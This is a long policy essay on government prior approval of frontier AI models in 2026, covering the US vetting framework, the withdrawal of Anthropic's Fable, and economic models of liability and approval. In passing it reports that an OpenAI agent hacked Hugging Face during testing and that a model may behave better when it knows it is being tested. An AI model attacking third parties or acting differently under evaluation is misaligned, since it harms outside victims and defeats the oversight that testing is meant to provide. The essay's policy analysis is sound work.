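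OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the models to a small group of customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the release started with about 20 partners and that the government approved each one. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but it had not expected either condition. It told Roytburg and Nolan, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), that it shared names and the government gave feedback. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest model did not reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but no complete working attack.

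OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of vetting should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had no real choice because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank calls the export controls an implicit threat against every later model. The sequence of events fits that reading, since Sacks himself said that Anthropic had refused a request before the letter came. But OpenAI had been showing its plans to officials for a month and had its own reasons for caution with a model that was better at hacking. Only its executives know whether it would have refused if Fable had stayed online.

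### The secret framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to selected companies at the White House. It didn't let them photograph or scan the document and has no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who were briefed.

The framework, as described to Axios in August (*Scoop*, 2026), covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. That makes the tests more realistic but leaves companies less time to fix any problems found.

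The framework doesn't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap, because the case for review before release is strongest for open models. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. One practical explanation is that many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary scheme has little hold over their makers. The scheme depends on companies that want to be in Washington's "good graces", a source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and "China doesn't care about that." But this doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models too.

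By September, even the participating companies didn't know how to start a review, who would see their models or exactly which models were covered. One source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summed up the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face that summer.

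In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose work depends on companies being free to share their models. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

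No public document explains what would count as failing, or what a developer could do about a bad result. The June order doesn't help, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Formally, a developer doesn't need to appeal a voluntary review, since it can release the model anyway. Anthropic's experience suggests what might happen next.

### Was it licensing?

The result is closer to prior approval than to licensing, because the government's decisions in June concerned individual models rather than firms. Critics on the left and right have nonetheless called it a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary order had become an involuntary approval regime, as its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order.

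Critics of the June order disagree about what was wrong with it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the power itself. It argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and that a government that can switch off a model whenever someone reports a flaw is a danger to the industry. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, thinks dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this "the worst version" of it, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic similarly supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and says the order did not meet that standard. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies. If the Commerce Department had had the legal power, it could, for example, have ordered a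 new classifier within a week and left the rest of Fable running.

The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the government names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart, without anyone else finding out. Nolan (2026) reports that smaller AI companies worry that rules they can't read may decide who gets a head start.

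There were specific grounds for suspecting that the government was pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against a vendetta, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. They don't settle the question, because the government ordered Anthropic to comply but only asked OpenAI.

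The June episode showed that a government can stop a frontier model within hours if the developer runs it on its own servers, and that companies will accept limits on a release even when no law requires them. But it is poor evidence on whether vetting makes people safer. Nobody knows whether criminals or foreign spies would have used the Amazon technique during the weeks when Fable was offline, and if Anthropic is right about the other models, they could have done the same work elsewhere. The episode is also a poor guide to how a statutory regulator would behave, because a body with published criteria might have cleared Fable in a day or kept it off the market for a year.

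### Congress after the elections

Several proposals in Congress would write federal oversight into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would assign it to a civilian-led body. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", where the June order places the decision about which models are covered. The Great American AI Act remained a draft. A Senate draft included the power to block releases, which the order disclaims. Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to new models, compared with 30 under the order, but opponents blocked the bill in September.

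Such a board, with access but no power to block releases, would be in much the same position as CAISI. If it found a serious danger, it could tell only the developer and the Commerce Department, which would again have to use export law.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill that sources saw as the only viable option before 2027. The accord signed that month was voluntary, so it did not take the place of a law.

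Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and it would take away some of his discretion. The new committee chairs can use hearings and subpoenas to demand the framework without his signature as soon as they take over, so the public may learn what is in it well before Congress agrees on a replacement.

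## What can prior approval achieve that penalties afterwards cannot?

Prior approval can keep a dangerous system away from the public even when its developer has little fear of punishment. A penalty deters only developers who expect to pay for the damage they cause. They have less reason to expect this if the damage would exceed everything they own, or if nobody could trace it back to them. Money also can't repair some harm. The case for approval is therefore strongest for systems that could cause rare and severe accidents, and weak for those whose faults show up quickly and do little damage before the developer fixes them.

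### Could an AI developer pay for the harm?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compared letting victims sue with setting safety rules in advance as ways to control accidents. He identified four factors that bear on the choice between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

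His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit into a formula. Let *x* be a firm's spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm. Society does best if the firm minimises *x + p(x)h*. But a firm with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, minimises

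$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the developer owns $10 billion, and there is an even chance that the victims sue. Liability then gives the developer reason to act as if the accident would cost $5 billion, a twentieth of the true amount. Shavell warns that the harm a party could do is often large compared with its assets, "even if the party is a large firm". A big AI company could compensate the families of patients whom its triage tool missed, but probably not the victims of a pandemic that its model helped someone to start.

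A legal maximum on fines weakens deterrence, just as limited assets do. A developer that would earn more than California's $1 million maximum by releasing a model a week early has little reason to wait if the fine is the only penalty. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of what AI policy can learn from the US medicines regulator, fines are often "a budget line" for rich technology firms.

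The chance of escaping a lawsuit varies more. Shavell had in mind pollution and other harms that are widely spread or hard to trace. A biased hiring tool fits, since each rejected applicant loses only a chance of a job and may never learn that software was involved. A cyberattack by a developer's own agent may not fit. When OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, the victim was a single company and the culprit soon became known.

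Developers usually know more about their risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. A developer has its AI system, the training data and its own test results. The regulator in Shavell's economic model can't see how much risk each firm poses, so it has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an authority could study each one separately, which it could never do for thousands of small makers of hiring tools. The authority may also know things that developers don't, such as which software flaws foreign spies are looking for.

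Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts spend money only after an accident, while an approval authority spends it on every application. This again matters most for cheap and numerous products.

Shavell's factors thus support regulating the few developers whose models could do enormous damage, but not abolishing liability. In his model, the best policy usually combines regulation and liability, with a lower safety standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing only if that threat is very weak.

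However, regulation in this model means a safety standard that firms must meet. A government could enforce such a standard through self-certification and later inspections, without requiring prior approval. Supporters of an official check before deployment need a further argument about timing to justify it.

### Harm that is too late to undo

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo once they have begun, but whose harm or benefit to others becomes clearer only then. A regulator who decides early has little information, while one who waits learns more but may find it expensive to act on.

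How hard it is to undo an AI release depends on how the developer releases the model. Nobody can recall open weights, so only a check before release can keep dangerous ones out of circulation. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but that doesn't reverse what users have already done with its help. A developer can also give the same model to millions of people on the same day, so a fault may do most of its damage before officials have read the first report.

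But a check before deployment may also come too late. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls testing before deployment necessary but not sufficient. It points out that thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release. A rule about deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, since OpenAI was still testing the agent. Stopping the attack would have required rules on how developers contain their models during testing, or a requirement to have a licence to develop them.

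A model can also become more dangerous after it passes review. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which people removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training, which could cost as little as $200. An authority reviewing a model with open weights would have to test what outsiders could turn it into, as well as the version the developer submitted.

### Who has to prove what

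An authority that wants to fine a company has to prove a breach. Under prior approval, the company has to show that its system meets the requirements before the system can go on the market. The AI Now Institute sees this shift in the burden of proof as one of the main attractions of prior approval.

The shift matters most when the evidence is unclear, as with the triage tool whose measured gap between groups could have been due to chance. An authority seeking a penalty would struggle to prove that the tool was unfair, so hospitals would go on using it. An approval authority could ask for a larger trial before approving the tool.

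A law could shift the burden of proof without requiring prior approval, for instance by presuming that a company broke the rules if it can't produce adequate test results on request. The company would then have to gather the evidence, but patients would be using the tool in the meantime.

A maker can show that a triage tool rarely misses heart attacks, but the burden may be impossible to meet for a general-purpose model, because no finite set of tests can show that it has no dangerous use. AI Now thinks approval modelled on medicines regulation best suits finished applications. For the underlying models it sees "potentially intractable challenges", because nobody can list every possible harm in advance, and it suggests looking to how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. An authority could still test a frontier model for a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons,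 but passing would mean only that the testers had not found those dangers.

### Evidence that nobody would otherwise collect

Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now project, has argued that people knew little about how medicines worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, the evidence that approval produces is as valuable as the decision itself. Drug companies must give the regulator large amounts of internal documentation. The regulator reworks it for the public, and doctors, insurers and researchers can then use it.

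A company has several reasons not to collect such evidence voluntarily. Trials cost money, rivals can learn from the results, and a bad result may help someone sue. When Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed triage tools, they found a shortage of studies, which is one example of the gap in evidence.

AI Now particularly wants evidence that AI systems work. Most AI policy focuses on harm, but nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. Approval rules don't always require evidence of benefit. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, by Grennan and Town, studies a period when the US regulator required medical devices to be safe and effective, while Europe's notified bodies certified only their safety.

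A disclosure law could produce some of the same evidence at lower cost, and AI Now concedes that documentation duties alone would be a large improvement. But approval gives a company a stronger reason to comply, because it can't sell its product until the regulator is satisfied. The study finds that the US medicines regulator's power over companies drops considerably once a product is on sale.

### Does a veto make firms test more?

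Two economic models describe how firms respond to a regulator with a veto. In the first, from Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run up to two tests, which cost money and have public results, and then either apply for approval or withdraw. The regulator demands higher quality than the firm does.

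Suppose a strong product starts with a record equivalent to 3 successes in 10 trials, a weaker one starts with 2 in 10, and the regulator requires an expected success rate of at least 32%. (These numbers are invented to fit the model.) One successful test raises the strong product to 4 in 11, or 36%, which is enough. The same result raises the weaker product only to 3 in 11, or 27%, so it needs a second success to reach 4 in 12, or 33%. Firms with good early results therefore tend to apply first, while the others keep testing or give up.

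But the regulator can't see which kind of product it is judging, and a weak product with one success looks the same as a strong one. Carpenter and Ting conclude that a veto deters the worst products but can't screen out those just below the standard. The regulator's errors also depend on the cost of testing. After a short period of testing, it is more likely to approve bad products from firms that can test cheaply, which are usually the largest. After a long period, the pattern reverses.

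Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, treat testing as a continuous flow of evidence. Everyone revises the probability *q* that the product is good as results arrive. If a good product brings the public a benefit *G* and a bad one does damage *B*, a regulator who had to decide immediately would approve when

$$qG - (1-q)B \ge 0$$

If a safe product brings a benefit of 10 and an unsafe one does damage of 90, the regulator should approve once *q*, the probability that the product is safe, reaches 90%. A firm that can apply only once, to a regulator that must then say yes or no, stops testing as soon as *q* reaches 90%, because more tests would cost money and might lower *q*.

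If the regulator can send the firm back to do more research, it will require more than 90%, so the products it approves have more evidence behind them. But because approval is harder to get, the firm also abandons doubtful products sooner, including some that further testing would have shown to be good. A stronger veto therefore leads to more testing of promising products and less testing of doubtful ones.

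Whether the public gains from prior approval depends on the cost of research and delay. If both costs are negligible, a powerful regulator that commits to a standard in advance makes no errors in the model. If research is expensive enough, society does better with a weaker regulator. AI probably falls between these cases, since software tests are much cheaper to run than clinical trials, but a delay of a few months is long in a market where AI models change quickly.

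The model also supports publishing the standard. In it, a regulator that commits to a standard in advance chooses a more lenient one than it would otherwise insist on, to keep firms from giving up too early, and both sides gain. This benefit is lost under the secret American framework, because developers can't know how much evidence will be enough.

Both models assume that a firm can't hide its failures. Henry and Ottaviani allow for private results, but only if the firm can prove what it discloses and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. AI developers can run thousands of tests in private and submit the most flattering results. An approval authority would need to make firms register tests before running them, or run its own. Even these measures might fail if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

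### Liability and reputation as substitutes

One objection to prior approval is that a developer already has enough reason to be careful, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) gives this objection some support. It compares liability, approval, and a power to order withdrawal, and finds that liability alone can achieve the best possible result, but only if the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product and pays for the whole damage of a bad one.

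Shavell's argument casts doubt on the second condition, and the first often fails too. A triage tool that saves lives may earn its maker much less than those lives are worth. In that case, full liability would discourage useful products, and the best policy in the model relies on approval and withdrawal instead, with lenient standards for both.

The same model predicts that an unregulated firm launches immediately and never withdraws its product. It predicts this because it assumes that the firm earns as much from a bad product as from a good one, which leaves out reputation. Developers do care about their reputations. Anthropic, for example, tested Fable's safeguards at length although no statute required approval. But reputation works less well for people who aren't customers. A hospital can stop buying a bad triage tool, but a company hacked by someone else's agent can't put pressure on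 the developer that way.

Approval might also strengthen the reputation of careful developers. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, ask whether approval changes what consumers believe about the products they can buy. If buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, an official check could help the careful ones sell their products. But it could also make buyers trust a system too much when reviewers have missed a fault.

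### When is a review worth the wait?

To compare the harm a review prevents with the benefit it delays, suppose a new AI system would bring the public 10 units of benefit a month, and a severe defect would cause 1,000 units of harm. A review takes 2 months and catches 60% of severe defects, which the maker then repairs without further delay. The reviewers also wrongly hold back 10% of systems with no severe defect for another 3 months.

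If the chance of a severe defect is 5%, the review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 units of harm. It costs 20 units in lost benefit during the 2 months, plus about 3 for the sound systems held back, or 23 in total. The review is worth having. If the chance is only 2%, it prevents 12 units of harm and still costs about 23. With *p* as the chance of a defect, the two sides are equal when

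$$600p = 20 + 3(1-p)$$

which gives a break-even chance of about 3.8%.

The calculation should use the chance of a defect that remains after the maker's own testing. If fear of lawsuits has already cut that chance from 5% to 2%, the review does more harm than good. The review is also less useful if the authority can withdraw a faulty system. If it could always do so after half the damage, the review would prevent only half as much harm, and the break-even chance would double to about 7.6%. If the possible harm were much larger, at 100,000 units, the review would be worthwhile at any chance of a defect above about 0.04%, so someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still consistently support prior approval.

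The example leaves out the cost of the reviewers and any extra testing that firms do because they expect a review. It also assumes that people have nothing else to use while they wait, although an older model may be able to do most of the same tasks. The answer depends heavily on the chance of a severe defect, and for a new frontier model nobody knows whether that is 2%, 5% or something else.

### Who wants prior approval?

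The campaign group ControlAI wants controls that begin well before deployment. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Large data centres would need a second, and companies building applications on a licensed model would need a third. The third would be granted automatically if the company did not significantly increase the model's abilities. The regulator could delete systems and pursue developers under criminal law, and it would enforce an outright ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

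Not all supporters of approval go that far. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that the AI Now Institute quotes, suggests requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

Developers' positions have varied by proposal. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators that he would create an agency to license AI work above a set capability level, with tests that a model must pass before release. OpenAI's later objection to the vetting of GPT-5.6 is consistent with his testimony, since a company can want a licensing law and still dislike improvised vetting by officials.

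Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, but this could be weaker than prior approval. If developers may release a model unless officials object, the government has to find the danger in time, and a slow or understaffed authority would let models through by default.

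## What does prior approval cost, and can it do harm?

Prior approval holds back good systems along with bad ones, and its costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones. It can also do harm if people trust an approved system too much, or if a government uses the veto against companies it dislikes. Nobody has measured these effects well for AI. The best numbers come from medical devices and Europe's data protection law, and they apply only partly to AI.

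### The wait

AI developers often replace their models within months. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, contrasts this with new aircraft, which the US aviation regulator takes five to nine years to review. An AI authority that slow would approve models only after people had stopped using them. The American proposals allow only 30 or 45 days, so the more realistic worry is that an authority will keep asking for more evidence because it hasn't decided what it needs.

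Something similar seems to happen with medical devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Stern, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the US approval process than later devices of the same kind. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The extra time had little to do with how novel the technology was. Smith School of Business' summary of the research, *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, says the delay makes smaller developers less likely to go first. Nearly every frontier model is the first of its kind in some respect, so an AI authority with vague criteria could repeat the problem each time.

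A delay can still be worthwhile. Grennan and Town estimated the value of device testing by comparing American and European rules. In their model, the stricter American policy was indistinguishable from the one that maximises total surplus (the combined gain to everyone in the market), and Europe could have gained from more testing. This is the best reply to the objection about delay, because it counts both the losses from waiting and the value of what the tests reveal. It may overstate the case for prior approval of AI, though, since an AI model may be on the market for only months, which leaves little time for the benefits of testing to outweigh those losses.

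To settle whether prior approval does more good than harm for AI, an authority would have to publish the dates it received and decided each application, and the defects it found. Someone would also have to estimate how much better each model awaiting approval was than the one people used in the meantime. Those figures could replace the invented ones in the break-even example.

### What happens to small firms

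A review costs about the same however many customers a product has. If it costs $2 million, a triage company with 1,000 hospital customers pays $2,000 per customer, and a newcomer with ten pays $200,000. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb such costs much more easily than start-ups could. On this view, Sam Altman's request to the Senate for licensing should not have surprised economists.

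Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the US communications regulator, draws on experience with more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The licences were supposed to prevent interference and encourage competition, but he writes that they came to protect the businesses that held them. The comparison is imperfect because two radio stations can't share a frequency, so one firm's licence shuts out another, whereas an AI authority could approve any number of models.

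The most direct measurements come from cases in which a regulator relaxed its rules. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of medical device that the US medicines regulator, the FDA, had moved into a more lightly regulated category with types whose category hadn't changed. The strictest category generally requires approval based on clinical evidence, which costs a firm $75 million on average. In the middle category, a firm typically has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs $24 million and takes ten months. (Both averages come from a survey of mostly early-stage firms.) The lightest category generally requires only registration.

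When device types moved from the strictest category to the middle one, entry by firms that had never submitted a device before rose by 600%. When device types moved from the middle category to the lightest, such entry rose by 72%, and the prices of outpatient procedures using those devices fell by 32%. The 600% rise started from a small base. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Fiedler gives the starting point as half a new device a year, rising by 2.3, with roughly 30% from new entrants.

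Rogers studied established products, such as soft contact lenses, and warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device can fail may increase risk. People are still discovering how frontier models can fail.

There is far more research on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR doesn't require firms to get their products approved, but it imposed compliance costs on almost everyone who handles Europeans' data, so it can be used to test how such costs affect new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to become popular fell nearly as much,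 so the lost apps included many that people would have wanted. The paper estimated the long-run loss at 32% of the benefit consumers got from apps, without counting any gain in privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had missed Google's own purge of outdated and low-quality apps. More than a month before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from Google's store in one day. Apple's store lost far less than a third of its apps.

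The purge makes it hard to attribute the mass exit to the GDPR. The evidence that the law reduced the number of new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry had also halved in Apple's store by late 2018. But entry began to fall in both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating it, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the market may have been maturing. The team also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. Those shares are substantial, but well below the third of apps that exited and the fall by half in new ones. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effects.

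Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains that clean comparisons are rare because the GDPR covers some 30 countries and affects many firms elsewhere. As a partial solution, one team compared British industries that the data protection authority scrutinised heavily with others, and found 12% less entry and 13% more exit in the heavily scrutinised ones. Another compared technology ventures in the EU and the United States, and found that the number of EU deals fell by 26%. That figure overstates the damage if some investors moved their money to the United States.

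The GDPR placed only a small burden on the average firm. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. It estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% but total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%. But averages can hide a heavy burden on small firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a global study in which technology firms' profits fell by about 2.1%, with smaller firms bearing a disproportionate share. It adds that such research doesn't measure the benefit to privacy, which isn't recorded in firms' accounts.

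Prior approval would therefore probably reduce entry in markets where many small firms needed it, such as those for hiring or triage tools. This objection is weaker for frontier models, because their few developers already spend far more on training than a review is likely to cost. But if the law defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing, smaller firms will gradually come under it as computing gets cheaper.

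### Can a certificate make people less safe?

Lyons also argues that approval modelled on medicines suits AI poorly. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks have limits that a trial can measure, but no trial can cover everything people might ask of a language model. An official certificate would therefore give "at most a false sense of security". The Amazon bypass of Fable 5 fits this description, since it came after weeks of official testing.

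However, a test that finds a danger is useful even if passing it proves little, and Lyons accepts that certification can reduce some risks. An authority could limit the false assurance by listing the dangers it tested for and calling the model "tested" instead of "safe".

A certificate can make matters worse only if it makes somebody less careful. It can do this by protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval in the strictest device category blocks many claims under state law. Devices in the middle category also had substantial protection in the 1990s. When the FDA moved some device types from the middle category to the lightest, their makers lost this defence, and Rogers found that serious adverse events fell. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit. Rogers found no detectable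 change in safety after a later round of deregulation, when makers had already lost the defence.

So an official check can do harm by weakening liability, at least for mature products. A legislature can remedy this fairly simply by stating in the approval law that approval is no defence in court. It would be harder to stop hospitals or employers from checking an approved system less carefully. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often staff override an AI tool before and after it is certified.

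### Favourites and enemies

When a company needs permission to release a product, officials can ask for something in return. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) imagines a government that first demands guardrails against cyber weapons and later asks why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel writes that China's algorithm registration began as a light requirement that applied after deployment, and that regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values".

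China shows that an approval system can become a tool of censorship, but its government controlled online speech long before it registered algorithms. The events of 2026 are more relevant to democracies, and they offer evidence on both sides. Castro, writing before the withdrawal of Fable, warned that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could hold up all the company's releases. Weeks later, the Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models without an approval law.

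Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes formal approval but considers the informal kind worse. A body created by statute would have to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals. That is a good but incomplete reply to the objection, since Londoño also accuses the FDA of ordering extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. To detect such abuse in AI, outsiders would need to check whether companies on bad terms with the government waited longer for approval than others with similar test results, which they can't do if the results and refusals are secret.

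### When does approval become a prior restraint?

Castro compares AI models to publishing, where the United States has long rejected approval in advance. American courts are much more hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens, than to punishment afterwards. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who both work at organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, examine whether requiring approval for AI models would be a prior restraint. They conclude that a licensing system could largely survive in court.

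Mark and Scher first consider which parts of a model are speech. In the 1990s, a federal court held that an academic's encryption program was speech because researchers used the code to exchange ideas. By that reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. It probably also protects a model's answers, as the speech of the person using the model. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of this, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

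The next step is to classify the restraint. A ban on publishing particular material is a "classic" prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research as secret would face this test. Licensing is an "administrative" restraint, which courts accept more readily if the law sets clear standards and requires prompt decisions that a judge can review. The government must also bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

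That last condition would undo the shift in the burden of proof that makes prior approval attractive, and an authority that was unsure about a model might have to approve it. But the courts don't require these safeguards when a licensing rule is content-neutral, meaning it regulates how people speak without regard to what they say.

How strictly a court would review the rule therefore depends largely on what the authority tests. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network concerns conduct, so a court might well treat it as content-neutral. The government would then need to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. If the authority tests whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, the test concerns text, and a court might apply its strictest standard, under which the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.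 Mark and Scher think the rule could still meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an organisation from teaching even conflict resolution to terrorist groups, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less confident about rules aimed at loss of control over AI, a risk that some judges may find too abstract.

The argument is fairly convincing for narrow tests of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't protect an authority that makes approval depend on a model's political opinions. Even a narrow test could be challenged, because safety training sometimes shifts a model's political slant as a side effect, and a developer could present that as censorship. Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle, since federal agencies make rules far more slowly than developers make models.

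### Release abroad, or to everyone

An approval authority has power only over developers who need its permission. Castro expects American firms to bear the cost of approval while foreign ones go on releasing open-weight models. The Brookings article compares these models to pirate radio. The communications regulator sends out vans to trace illegal stations, but it can't trace a model running on somebody's computer that way.

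The GDPR offers some evidence on whether firms move to escape a rule. It applies to any firm that serves people in the EU, so a firm can't escape it by moving its head office. Johnson reports that foreign firms sometimes complied better than European ones, and that some global companies applied the same practices everywhere. But some clinical trials moved from the EU to countries with weaker data protection. Similarly, an AI approval law would probably bind a company that wants to sell to local hospitals, but be hard to enforce against a developer that posts its model's weights online from another country.

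The best reply to the objection about open models is that approval gives software companies time to repair their products. If open models take six months to match the best closed models, a veto over closed models can delay a dangerous ability by up to six months, but if they take six weeks, the veto achieves little. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the Fable exploit suggests that the delay for that ability was already zero. A better test would be to record how long open models take to catch up on each ability, and how many real attacks use models outside the authority's reach.

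### Rules that miss their target

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that rules, including ones milder than prior approval, can fail to reduce the harm that prompted them, which they call "regulatory mismatch". Suppose a government restricts large language models to prevent biological attacks. Someone determined to make a weapon could use a smaller, specialised model that the rule doesn't cover, and officials would lose sight of the work. The restriction also wouldn't strengthen any weak controls on laboratories and their suppliers. Language models have improved greatly since the essay appeared, which strengthens the case for restricting them, but better laboratory controls would still catch people who use no AI at all.

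Even a rule well suited to addressing one harm can worsen another, which Guha and colleagues call "value conflict". For example, adding random noise to data can protect privacy but can also hide racial disparities that an auditor needs to see.

The essay applies this reasoning to four common proposals. Disclosure fails if developers can't produce the information or officials can't check it. A law requiring an explanation for every decision would face this problem, because modern AI systems are hard to explain with current methods. Registration can overwhelm an agency with entries, and the criteria for registering, such as a model's size, may not reflect how dangerous the model is. Licensing may entrench the largest companies, and it needs a safety standard that suits all of a model's uses, which is very hard to write. Auditing can be effective, but it is expensive and requires agreed criteria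 and auditors who are truly independent of the company.

This is a strong argument against a single licence meant to guarantee safety, fairness and privacy together, but it doesn't rule out prior approval. A rule that a model must pass a hacking test before release fits the harm it is meant to prevent much better, provided the test resembles real attacks.

### What the objectors would do instead

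Loesel and Castro would keep testing voluntary. Loesel supports a version in which developers would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, access to models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then warn the owners of vulnerable systems. This avoids most of the delay and gives officials no formal veto to abuse, but a reckless developer can refuse to take part or ignore the results.

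Lyons prefers to let lawsuits show which designs cause injury and to let industry standards develop from the results. Rogers's findings on devices give this approach some support, but the safety gains came mainly from large firms, as one would expect from Shavell's point about limited assets. Under liability, there is also no official check before the first accident.

The Brookings article proposes a new federal agency that would hold every AI provider, large or small, to standards for the effects of AI. The agency would be modeled on the radio rules that applied even to Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, but left its design to the manufacturer. Without a check before release, such an agency could act only once a product was in use. Standards for effects can be combined with a check before release, however, as they are for household electronics that carry certification seals.

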